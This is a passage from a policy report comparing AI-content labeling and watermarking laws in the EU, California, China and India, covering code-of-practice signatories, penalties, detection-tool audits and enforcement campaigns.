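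This seems to have hurt Anthropic. After the news, many Claude users canceled their subscriptions and complained on social media, according to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, which gives no number. Some feared that if a detector found the mark in their writing, people would assume Claude had done all the work. Nemecek and colleagues had predicted such a loss for the early mover. The grace period made the loss somewhat worse, because competitors had until December to mark the output of their existing products.

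Neither company lets the public check text for a watermark. Anthropic offers a free public tool for reading the metadata in files, but its text detector is in a private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organizations and some business customers. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. Restricting access is reasonable for now because a 1 percent error rate can produce false accusations, but it means ordinary readers get no direct benefit from the text watermark. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* concludes that Anthropic's policy is narrower than coverage of it suggested.

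### What a signature is worth

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so a signatory can point to it to show compliance in every EU country. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove that its own methods are good enough. It may have to compare them with the code point by point, and may get more requests for information.

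Signing the code still doesn't guarantee compliance. The Omnibus law states that the code has limited legal effect and doesn't create a presumption of conformity, under which a company is treated as compliant until someone shows otherwise. The law also removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU through a formal act of approval. The Commission can still write binding common rules, but only if it finds the code inadequate, and it has already found the code adequate.

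This creates an odd incentive not to sign. A signatory that leaves a 300-token text unmarked has broken a specific commitment, which is easy to prove, while a company that never signed can argue about what "technically feasible" means. The extra paperwork for non-signers is meant to offset this. Non-signers will also find it harder over time to claim that signed metadata and two layers of marking are infeasible if most large competitors use both. General Motors' catalytic converters put similar pressure on Ford and Chrysler.

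By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The deployers' section had 219 signatories and the providers' section 103, so 56 organizations had signed both. The provider total says little about how much AI content carries a mark. It includes Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and several companies that sell marking tools. The names matter more:

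| Signed the providers' section | Not on the list on November 18 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI |

Some companies that aren't on the list still mark their output. Adobe Firefly and xAI's Grok, for example, both add C2PA metadata. But the code also requires a second layer of marking, a detection tool and, from February, detection that works across providers. Neither Midjourney nor xAI has promised to provide these.

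Google and Meta signed with complaints. Massin (2026) wrote in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google supports transparency but fears that "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" will confuse people. Meta warned of a growing array of labels "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. Labels can confuse people, as Meta's own "Made with AI" episode showed. But the section that Google and Meta signed covers marks that only software reads, so their objection applies to the deployers' section, which neither company has signed.

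### Brussels for the giants, national offices for the rest

The Omnibus law divides enforcement between the AI Office and the member states according to who built the system.

| Who has to comply | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A provider whose system runs on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT | AI Office |
| The provider of an AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
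| A company whose product runs on another company's model | National authority |
| A professional user who publishes a deepfake | National authority, unless the user belongs to the same corporate group as the provider |

The law makes a few exceptions, for instance for AI in certain regulated products. The AI Office oversees Grok because xAI built its own model and Grok is part of X. It would oversee Midjourney only if Midjourney's image model counts as general-purpose. Otherwise a national authority would have to take the case.

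The AI Office can demand information from the companies it supervises, inspect their offices, order them to give it access to an AI system, and restrict a system or withdraw it from the market. It can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding, much as the FCC does with consent decrees. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can fine it or impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the daily penalty could reach nearly €14 million, more than T-Mobile would have owed in total for missing all its 2003 milestones. The largest possible fine for the same company is €3 billion.

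Such a penalty is also credible because the AI Office can fine one company any amount up to the limit without penalizing others, a choice the EPA did not have in 1973. For companies the EU classes as small or medium-sized, or as "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Such a company with €100 million in turnover therefore risks at most €3 million for leaving its output unmarked, while the limit for a larger company is at least €15 million.

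National authorities are less ready. The AI Act required member states to name theirs by August 2025, and the Omnibus law cites their lateness as a reason for delaying the high-risk rules. Poland's AI office started work on October 28, 2026, almost three months after Article 50 began to apply, with power to inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines, according to 凤凰网科技. A national authority that suspects one of the big providers has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months, as long as the grace period, to say whether it will.

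The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. The Omnibus law requires that the office get adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money depends on a separate decision. The office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it wins its case against them.

Proof is likely to be the hardest part of enforcement. The EU's technical standards for marking and for interoperable detection are still in development, so a case against a weak mark would depend on what was feasible. A case against a missing mark would be much simpler, because an inspector could generate a hundred images, look for metadata and a watermark, and find neither. The FCC's robocall removals were likewise mostly over paperwork. The AI Office or a national authority would have the easiest case against an image generator that adds no mark, and the hardest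 against a chatbot whose text watermark disappears when a user rewrites a few sentences.

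## The California AI Transparency Act

California's law covers social platforms and cameras, which the EU's marking duty leaves out, but it does not cover text. Its penalties are also much lower than the EU's, at about $1.8 million for a company that breaks one rule for a whole year. The legislature passed the act in 2024, delayed and extended it in 2025, and rewrote it in September 2026, 59 days after it took effect.

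### The act as signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 19, 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Such a company had three main duties:

1. It had to offer a free public tool that could tell whether its own system had created or altered an image, video or sound recording. Users had to be able to upload a file, paste a link or connect their own software to the tool.
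2. It had to give its users the option of adding a visible label (a "manifest disclosure") to what they made.
3. It had to put a hidden, machine-readable mark (a "latent disclosure") in everything the system created, whether the user wanted one or not.

The hidden mark had to give the company's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It had to follow widely accepted industry standards, be detectable by the company's own tool, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The requirements on content and permanence applied only as far as was technically feasible, but the detection requirement had no such exception.

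A company that licensed its system had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking function. If it learned that a licensee had disabled marking, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours.

The act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county lawyers can sue, and if they win, the defendant pays their legal fees. A company that failed to provide a detection tool for a year would therefore owe $1,825,000, while the EU's maximum fine for a large company is at least €15 million. The clause about days suggests that the legislature did not intend to count every unmarked image as a separate violation, though a prosecutor could try to do so. Under that reading, a service that made a million unmarked images in a day would owe $5 billion.

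The flat rate also treats a giant and a startup alike, which mattered less when the act covered only systems with a million users.

### A delay with new duties attached

In October 2025, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which moved the act's start from January 1, 2026 to August 2, 2026. The EU's marking duty was then due to begin on the same day, so companies could prepare for both at once. The signing came 80 days before the original start date, which gave companies fair warning of the delay, unlike those waiting for the EU's own delay.

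In return for the seven-month delay, the legislature extended the act to more of the companies that handle a file on its way from the AI tool to the viewer.

| Who | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | August 2, 2026 | Mark images, video and audio, and offer a tool that reads the marks |
| Large online platforms | January 1, 2027 | Find standard marks, show them to users and leave them in the file |
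| Sites that host downloadable AI models | January 1, 2027 | Don't knowingly offer a model that adds no mark |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | January 1, 2028 | Mark recordings by default, on devices first produced for sale from that date |

The EU later gave older systems until December 2 to comply, but California gave them no extension. For four months, of the two laws, only California's applied to image generators already on the market.

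### Seven companies without a tool

In August 2026, Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS looked for the detection tools that the act had just made compulsory. They chose thirteen companies whose traffic exceeded a million a month, according to estimates by the web analytics firms Semrush or Similarweb. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice generator ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public tool. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests on the tools they found, and only one company's tool recognized every image its own generator had made.

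Indicator wrote that the seven companies were "in seeming contravention" of their legal obligations. "Seeming" is the right word because, although the missing tools are good evidence of a breach, a company on the list would have had at least three possible defenses in August.

A company could have disputed the traffic figures, because the act counted users of the AI system and website visits measure that only loosely, especially for TikTok, where most visitors never use the AI features. It could also have argued that it did make a tool available, even though it hadn't built the tool itself. Several public sites read C2PA metadata from any company, and the 2024 text was unclear about whether pointing users to one of them was enough. Or it could have had a tool that the testers missed, though a tool that professional investigators can't find is hardly "publicly accessible".

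The test results are harder to treat as breaches. Five of the six tools missed at least one image, but that count doesn't distinguish a tool that catches 19 images in 20 from one that catches none, and the act sets no accuracy rate. The clause that required each mark to be detectable by the company's tool is more useful to a prosecutor. If a tool fails on an unaltered file from the company's generator, either the mark is missing or the tool can't read it, and both would have broken that clause. A failure on a cropped screenshot would be much weaker evidence of a breach.

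The case is weakest under EU law. Gonzalez reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that the seven seemed to violate both laws, but the EU's grace period for older systems had not ended. In California, the audit would have justified a letter from the attorney general asking each of the seven where its tool was, but a court would have required more evidence.

### SB 1000, clause by clause

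Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the 2024 act, introduced SB 1000 to revise it in February 2026. The Senate passed the bill 33–1 in May and the Assembly passed it 72–0 in August, with no organization registering opposition. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, and it took effect immediately. The news organization CalMatters (2026) gives the full text and the votes.

| Subject | 2024 act | After SB 1000 | Effect |
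|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than a million monthly users | No minimum | Stricter |
| Exempt entertainment | Games, television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences" not made by users | Games only | Stricter |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | What the system created | What it created or altered, except for minor edits | Stricter |
| What the mark must state | Company, system, time, identifier | Also whether the system created or altered the content | Stricter |
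| Visible label | Company must offer the option | No duty | Looser |
| Tool | The company's own, on a plain reading | A third party's tool will do | Looser |
| Technical feasibility | Excuses gaps in two of the mark's features | Can excuse gaps in any of them | Looser |
| Licensee that disables marking | Company must revoke the license | Company may warn the licensee instead | Looser |
| AI tools for disabled people | Covered | Exempt until 2029 | Looser |
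| Name of the tool | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool" | Corrective |
| Version of the system | "Version number" | "Version information" | Corrective |

Renaming the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool" makes users a little less likely to conclude that a picture is real when the tool finds nothing. The old name suggested that the tool could judge any picture, but it can only look for one company's marks.

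**Durability.** The requirement that marks be extraordinarily difficult to remove dates from 2024, although Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists it among the changes. Only the words "or tamper with" are new, but they may matter in practice. Signed metadata shows when someone has tampered with it but is easy to remove, while a watermark is harder to remove but easier to misuse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, describes how someone can make a real photograph look fake by feeding it into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A company that wants to resist both removal and tampering probably needs both kinds of mark, which the EU's code generally expects.

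The 2024 act required marks to be consistent with widely adopted standards, in almost those words, although Becker said it didn't. The problem was that the 2025 law requires platforms to read a mark only if it follows specifications from "an established standards-setting body", so a company could have used a mark that was common in the industry but that no platform had to read. SB 1000 narrows this gap but doesn't quite close it, because the hidden mark must now work with "widely recognized industry standards", which is still a different phrase. For example, Google's SynthID watermark is arguably a widely recognized standard, since other AI companies are adopting it, but Google created it and no standards body issued it. A company that used only SynthID might comply while platforms lawfully ignored its marks.

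The most useful change in SB 1000 may be that the mark has to distinguish created content from altered content, so a platform can label them differently. The metadata behind Meta's "Made with AI" label didn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented scene. The bill also exempts some edits from marking, including cropping, resizing, sharpening, color changes and the removal of background noise. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a civil society group, told the committee that this list needed more work. Cropping can mislead, for instance by cutting a person out of a photograph, but people have always been able to do that without AI.

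CITED also objected to the loss of the visible label, which it called the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. Becker argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. The experiments on labeled images partly support him, since participants became more willing to believe false claims shown with unlabeled pictures. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, added that offenders reportedly label real images of child abuse as AI-generated so investigators will set them aside.

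Neither argument is a very good reason to drop this duty. Offenders can type a false label themselves whatever an AI company offers, and Becker's worry applies equally to the notices that platforms must show from January 2027, which the legislature kept. A better reason is that the option did little, because users decided whether to add the label and those who wanted to deceive would have declined.

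**Third-party tools and the lost threshold.** Without a minimum size, the act covers a student who puts an image generator online, and a month without a detection tool would cost that student $150,000. Because the act now allows third-party tools, the student can add standard metadata and link to a public site that reads it, as long as the link is easy to find in the generator's interface. Becker justified the wider coverage by the low cost of marking compared with the cost of developing a model. That is fair for a company that trains its own model but may be less fair to small developers who adapt someone else's. Large companies lost nothing from the wider coverage, since the act already covered them and now covers their smaller rivals too. This may help explain why industry was so friendly to the bill.

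The old rule required a company to cut off a licensee within four days of discovering that the licensee had removed marking. The new one gives the company three days either to end the licensee's authorization or to send a warning. A licensee that gets a warning has four days to restore marking or stop using the system, and to report which it has done. If it does neither, the company must tell the attorney general, but has no deadline for this, so a week can pass before the state hears of the problem. The company has no duty to check what its licensees do.

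The committee says these changes better fit common licensing practices, and the claim has some merit. A developer who publishes a model under an open license often doesn't know who is using it and may have no practical way to revoke the license. TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that the June draft still made model developers police their customers. The final version moves much of that work to the licensee and the attorney general. TechNet did not get the exemption it wanted for systems sold to businesses.

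**Speech devices.** Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of their own. A mark on that audio would label a person's own words as synthetic and might reveal a disability. Becker feared that a permanent exemption would attract impostors. Speech devices are therefore exempt only until January 1, 2029, after which the mark must state whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. Until then, a company that falsely claims the exemption owes $50,000 a day, ten times the ordinary penalty. The later rule doesn't really resolve the privacy complaint, because a mark that identifies a speech device also reveals that its user needs one.

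### Fifty-nine days under the old text

The legislature had meant to finish SB 1000 before August 2. It finished late, so for 59 days companies had to offer a visible label, a requirement the Senate had already voted to abolish. The day after the act took effect, the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), advised companies to check the status of the pending bills "before implementing or updating their compliance programs". This is the early mover's problem from the car cases on a smaller scale, because companies that waited saved the money that others spent on building the label on time, and the label stopped being compulsory two months later.

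SB 1000 also bars anyone from continuing a lawsuit filed before September 30 if the conduct at issue is legal under the new text. In effect, this gives companies that waited a retroactive grace period, which covers more than the visible label. Any of Indicator's seven companies that already linked prominently to a suitable outside tool in August would be safe from a suit filed before September 30. A company that offered no tool could still be sued, and by December 5 it would have been in violation for 126 days, at a cost of $630,000.

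### What platforms must do from January

The platform duty covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging apps that had more than two million monthly users in the past year. A second bill signed on September 30, AB 2713, rewrote the duty but kept its date (CalMatters, 2026). A platform will have to check files for information about their origin, tell users clearly whether it found any and which AI system or camera the information identifies, and let them inspect the details. To the extent technically feasible, it also may not "knowingly strip" that information.

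These duties match the points where marks got lost in the tests of 2025 and 2026. After the Washington Post's test, the eight platforms could not easily claim they didn't know they were removing Content Credentials. LinkedIn and Instagram missed images in Indicator's March 2026 audit, apparently because each read only one of two metadata formats. Both formats come from established industry bodies, so the act seems to require each platform to read both. If the act works as written, a repeat of that audit in 2027 should find labels on nearly every file, since the three companies whose tools Indicator used all mark their images.

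The duty has limits that such an audit would not show. Platforms can ignore any mark that doesn't follow a standards body's specification, and they don't have to look for AI content that carries no mark. A deceptive video would carry no mark to detect if its generator didn't add one or if someone had screen-recorded it. The phrase "clearly and conspicuously" also leaves open to dispute how small a tag can be.

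Copyright owners won the main change in AB 2713. The 2025 text gave platforms three ways to let users inspect a file's origin. One was to let users download the file with its origin data attached, which copyright owners feared would help piracy. The new text allows a download of the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to something else. That condition is sensible, because otherwise a forger could paste the credentials of a real photograph onto a fake. An early version of the bill would have raised the daily penalty from $5,000 to $5,500, but the legislature dropped the increase.

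The rule for hosting sites is a form of gatekeeping, since it keeps models that add no mark off the sites where people download them. SB 1000 widened the rule indirectly, because the rule refers to the marking duty, which used to apply only to systems with a million users and now applies to all of them. But a site breaks the rule only if it knows that a model adds no mark, and the state keeps no list of such models comparable to the FCC's list of phone carriers. Many downloadable image models also leave marking to separate software, and it is unsettled whether such a model "places" a mark at all.

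The camera rule will take years to matter because it covers only new devices. Older ones will stay in use for a long time, as older phones did after phones that could locate a 911 caller went on sale, and meanwhile a missing camera mark will prove nothing about a photograph. The state can buy a phone in a shop and test it, as the FCC could with televisions. The penalty is weaker, though, because the FCC fined television makers such as Funai for each set, while the penalty under California's act is per day. A maker that sells ten million phones without the feature therefore seems to owe no more than one that sells a hundred.

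### Who has enforced it

Nobody appears to have sued under the act by early December 2026. When Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September over incidents involving its models, it said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November Bonta sued the company. According to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes a case about safety claims and public risk. Neither account mentions labeling.

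Four months without a case is too short a time to conclude that the act won't be enforced. The FCC took only three months to act over missing television tuners, but it had dealt with the manufacturers for years. Still, the legislature doesn't seem to have planned for much enforcement. Its fiscal analysts expected only "potential minor costs" to the state's Department of Justice. City attorneys may be more active enforcers. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued operators of websites that make fake nude images, and under this act a city that wins also recovers its legal fees.

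The easiest first case would be against a company that has neither a tool nor a link to one, since the city would need little more than screenshots of its website. Given the size of the penalty, a large company would probably build the tool rather than fight the case.

### Congress, the White House and the courts

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI in place of fifty state ones. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so this one relies on lawsuits and money. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo from the attorney general, set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. According to JD Supra's *March 2026*, the order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, especially those that compel disclosures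 in possible violation of the First Amendment. A labeling law could fit that description, though the order names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

Commerce missed its deadline and had still not published the list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The federal government's best-known case is also about Colorado, where it joined a suit by xAI in April (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The threat may have worked better on states that hadn't yet passed laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the prospect of losing federal broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back.

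Congress could override California's act, but two drafts from 2026 suggest that the effect would depend heavily on the wording. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year bar on certain state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bar would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California's act might survive because it mostly regulates what a service puts in its output, though a company could argue that some watermarks have to be trained into the model. A Senate draft in September seemed a greater threat to the act. It would override state AI laws in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI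 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither draft had become law by December. After Democrats won Congress in November, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Gonzalez reports that Washington State plans similar labeling requirements starting in January, and that Oregon and New York are expected to follow.

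Two cases about other California laws hint at how a First Amendment challenge to the Act might go. In the first, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In the second, the technology trade group NetChoice is challenging a law requiring mental health warnings on social media, which it says would make platforms a "mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

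A hidden mark with a company's name and a date looks much more like the first law than the second, since it states facts that the company knows and nobody seriously disputes. The platform duty is more open to legal challenge, because from January it will make companies display information about other people's posts. But that information will also be factual, and the platform will only be passing on what the file already contains.

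## Labeling rules in China, India and South Korea

China, India and South Korea all brought their labeling rules into force on the announced dates, between September 2025 and February 2026. India weakened the visible label before its rules began, and South Korea suspended the fines. China did neither, though it had chosen marks that companies could easily add. Less than eight months after China's rules took effect, its internet regulator summoned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin, over poorly labeled AI content. Nobody appears to have sued under California's act in its first four months.

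### A corner label and a hidden field

China first told companies to label fake audio and video in rules that took effect in January 2020, but those rules never defined a "prominent" label, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other agencies issued much more detailed measures, due to start on September 1. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) translates them into English. The measures came with a mandatory national standard. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard and explains that such standards carry almost the authority of law.

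Services whose output could mislead the public, such as chatbots, voice cloners and image generators, must add a visible label.

| Content | Minimum visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small raised "AI", at the start, end or middle |
| Image | Words in a corner or along an edge, at least 5 percent as high as the shortest side |
| Video | The same size, from the opening frame, for at least two seconds |
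| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the label's text must be at least 54 pixels high. The shortest compliant label, AI生成, would cover about 0.4 percent of the frame. Labels later in the video are optional, so trimming the first two seconds can remove the only label.

Every AI-generated file also needs a hidden label, even if the file couldn't mislead anyone. The label is a metadata field called "AIGC" that records whether AI made the content, which company's service made it, which platform last spread it, and an identification number from each. The standard includes a spare field for security data, but companies don't have to use it. Unlike C2PA's labels, a hidden label can therefore be unsigned, so someone who knows how to edit metadata could add one to a real photograph. Watermarks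 are optional.

Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, defended these choices in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu wrote that watermarking was too demanding for most small and medium-sized websites, and that recording every platform a file passed through would cost too much. If a video travels from Douyin to Weibo to WeChat, the label will name the AI company and WeChat but not Douyin or Weibo. China's standard requires a weaker mark than the EU's, one that ordinary websites could meet in six months.

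### What a platform has to look for

The measures sort uploads into three groups, and the standard gives each a code that the platform writes into the file.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user says AI made it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

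China's measures require platforms to check each file for a hidden label, but platforms have to flag suspected AI content only when they detect it, and the measures do not specify how thoroughly they must look. A platform with a poor detector therefore has less to label and breaks no numerical limit. This supports Yu, who writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, to spare platforms the cost. Qian and *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, both say that platforms must actively detect AI content.

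App stores must ask every developer whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labeling materials before listing it. This is gatekeeping, like the FCC's list of phone carriers, except that private companies do the checking. Providers must also submit labeling materials to the state when they register an algorithm with the CAC or undergo a safety assessment. The register held 5,822 algorithms in November 2025, about two-thirds of them for generative AI services, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

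The measures also let a provider supply output without the visible label if the user requests it, the service agreement makes the user responsible for labeling, and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The hidden label has to stay. The exemption suits an illustrator who doesn't want a caption across a picture, but ByteDance turned it into a selling point. Its image and video generator, Dreamina, puts visible labels on free users' output but not on paying users' output, Qian reports.

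The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws. *The Label Mandate*, a commentary by jeffxiong, puts the maximum fine at 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. That amount is negligible for ByteDance, so the pressure to comply has to come from the CAC's other powers.

### Eleven million removals

In February 2026, more than five months after the rules began, the CAC announced that it had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, TechNode (2026) reported. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labeling mandate. The table compares it with other campaigns. The 2025 figures come from *The Label Mandate*, those for short videos from Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), and the last two rows from *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個*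 (2026) by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalized | AI products, sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, April–June 2025, before the rules began | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Unlabeled AI content, February 2026 | 543,000 | 13,421 | |
| Illegal short videos, January–May 2026 | 520,000 | 68,000 | |
| AI misuse from April 2026, first phase | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
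| AI misuse, second phase, to September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

Only the February campaign was mainly about labels, and its count also included fabricated stories and impersonation. The campaign that began in April covered violent content, harm to minors and "digital swill", which includes material with "harmful values", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The totals therefore mix deception with content the state dislikes for other reasons, and nobody outside the CAC can separate the two.

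The February removals equaled only about 0.4 percent of the videos Chinese users upload in a day, which Qian puts at more than 130 million.

In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over AI labeling failures: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character app Catbox, and Dreamina, according to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The CAC demanded explanations, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalized the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). These penalties are mild, but the CAC imposed them on one of the country's most powerful technology companies, and a manager may care more about a personal penalty than the company does about $14,000.

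People who post AI content already had to declare it, but someone who said nothing could claim to have forgotten. In May the CAC barred platforms from publishing a short video until the uploader picks a category, such as "AI-generated content", "marketing information" or "no label required" for footage of real events. A deceptive uploader now has to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence. But because the uploader picks only one category, the maker of an AI-generated advertisement could choose "marketing information" and not disclose the AI. In July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* (2026), the CAC confirmed that platforms had acted against users who labeled improperly.

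### What officials count and what outsiders see

Yu's article reports the main official claims of success. In the first four months of the rules, Doubao, DeepSeek and other big AI services labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo put notices on more than 220 million. A government standards committee surveyed internet users a month after the rules took effect. It found that 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60 percent thought the labels helped them recognize AI content.

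The 150 billion must consist largely of chatbot answers that nobody posted, so it is a poor measure of what people see in their feeds. The 220 million can be compared with China's 2025 output of AI audio and video clips, which Xinhua put at more than 2 billion. A third of a year's clips is about 670 million, so the platforms' notices would cover one clip in three if every notice went on a clip and people posted every clip they made. The true share would be lower because some notices went on pictures and text, but higher because many people don't post their clips. The official numbers don't show which effect is larger.

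Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports findings from a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content rose by nearly 40 percent, and in one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news, investigators traced the source in 12 hours instead of the usual 72. The tracing claim rests on one case, but it is plausible because the hidden label contains an ID number and the name of the service that made the file. More skepticism could be good or bad, depending on whether people also came to doubt real footage.

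Independent observers were much less impressed. ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos on Chinese social media in February 2026, and Qian still found many on WeChat and Xiaohongshu (Rednote in English) in early June, during another campaign. Both looked through feeds without counting, so their accounts show that labeling failures were common but not how common. No published audit seems to have tested Douyin or WeChat as Indicator tested Instagram and YouTube. Such a test would cost little and would reveal more about compliance than any figure the CAC has released.

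Some of the failures occur because OpenAI and Google don't write the Chinese metadata field, so a platform that checks only for that field will find nothing in a video made with Sora or Google's Veo. In ChinaTalk's view, these clips are popular partly because Chinese generators avoid subversive jokes. Chinese companies' foreign products pose the same problem. The overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 adds no visible label by default, according to Qian, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

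Other people remove the labels deliberately. Xinhua's reporters found sellers offering to erase them for as little as 9.9 yuan, about $1.40, and custom services costing thousands. The measures forbid both the removal and the tools, but Qian found such tools on the shopping site Taobao and the code-sharing site GitHub, and noted that some AI companies' own watermark removers work on their labels. Xinhua's finding is more credible because Xinhua is state media and had reason to report a success.

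Platforms also label some human work as AI-made. Creators complained that platforms had mislabeled their paintings, articles and videos and then limited or removed them, according to Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*. Some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that they drew it. Xiaohongshu gets more than 9 million posts a day. If a tenth of them were AI-made and its detector wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the rest, it would mislabel about 81,000 human posts a day. The regulator counts the labels that platforms add but publishes no count of the wrong ones, so platforms that want to appear compliant have a reason to over-label.

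Xiaohongshu did more than the measures required. In February 2026, after complaints about videos impersonating public figures, it said it would restrict the reach of AI posts that users hadn't labeled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). From January to April it handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts. Qian attributes this to commercial interest, because the site markets itself as a place for contact between real people. A platform that earns its money from traffic has less reason to be strict, though the same measures apply to it.

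### India drops the 10 percent label

In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed a labeling rule that was easy to measure. A label would have had to cover at least 10 percent of an image or video, or fill the first 10 percent of an audio clip. On the phone video above, a full-width label would have been 192 pixels high, with about 24 times the area of the smallest Chinese label. A one-minute recording would have opened with a six-second notice.

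The ministry published the final rules on February 10, 2026, and they took effect on February 20. The label need only be "prominent", which *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) describes as leaving room for technical and creative differences. Companies must also add permanent metadata or another identifier where feasible. The rules exclude routine good-faith editing, changes that improve accessibility, and some educational uses.

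There were good reasons to drop the 10 percent requirement. A band across a tenth of every picture would annoy people, including those who had used AI only to make a harmless illustration, and give them a strong motive to crop it off. But a regulator can prove that a label is too small more easily than it can prove that one isn't prominent. The final rules also emphasize speed, which the draft barely addressed. *AI Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Fox Mandal, describes the changes from the draft as substantial.

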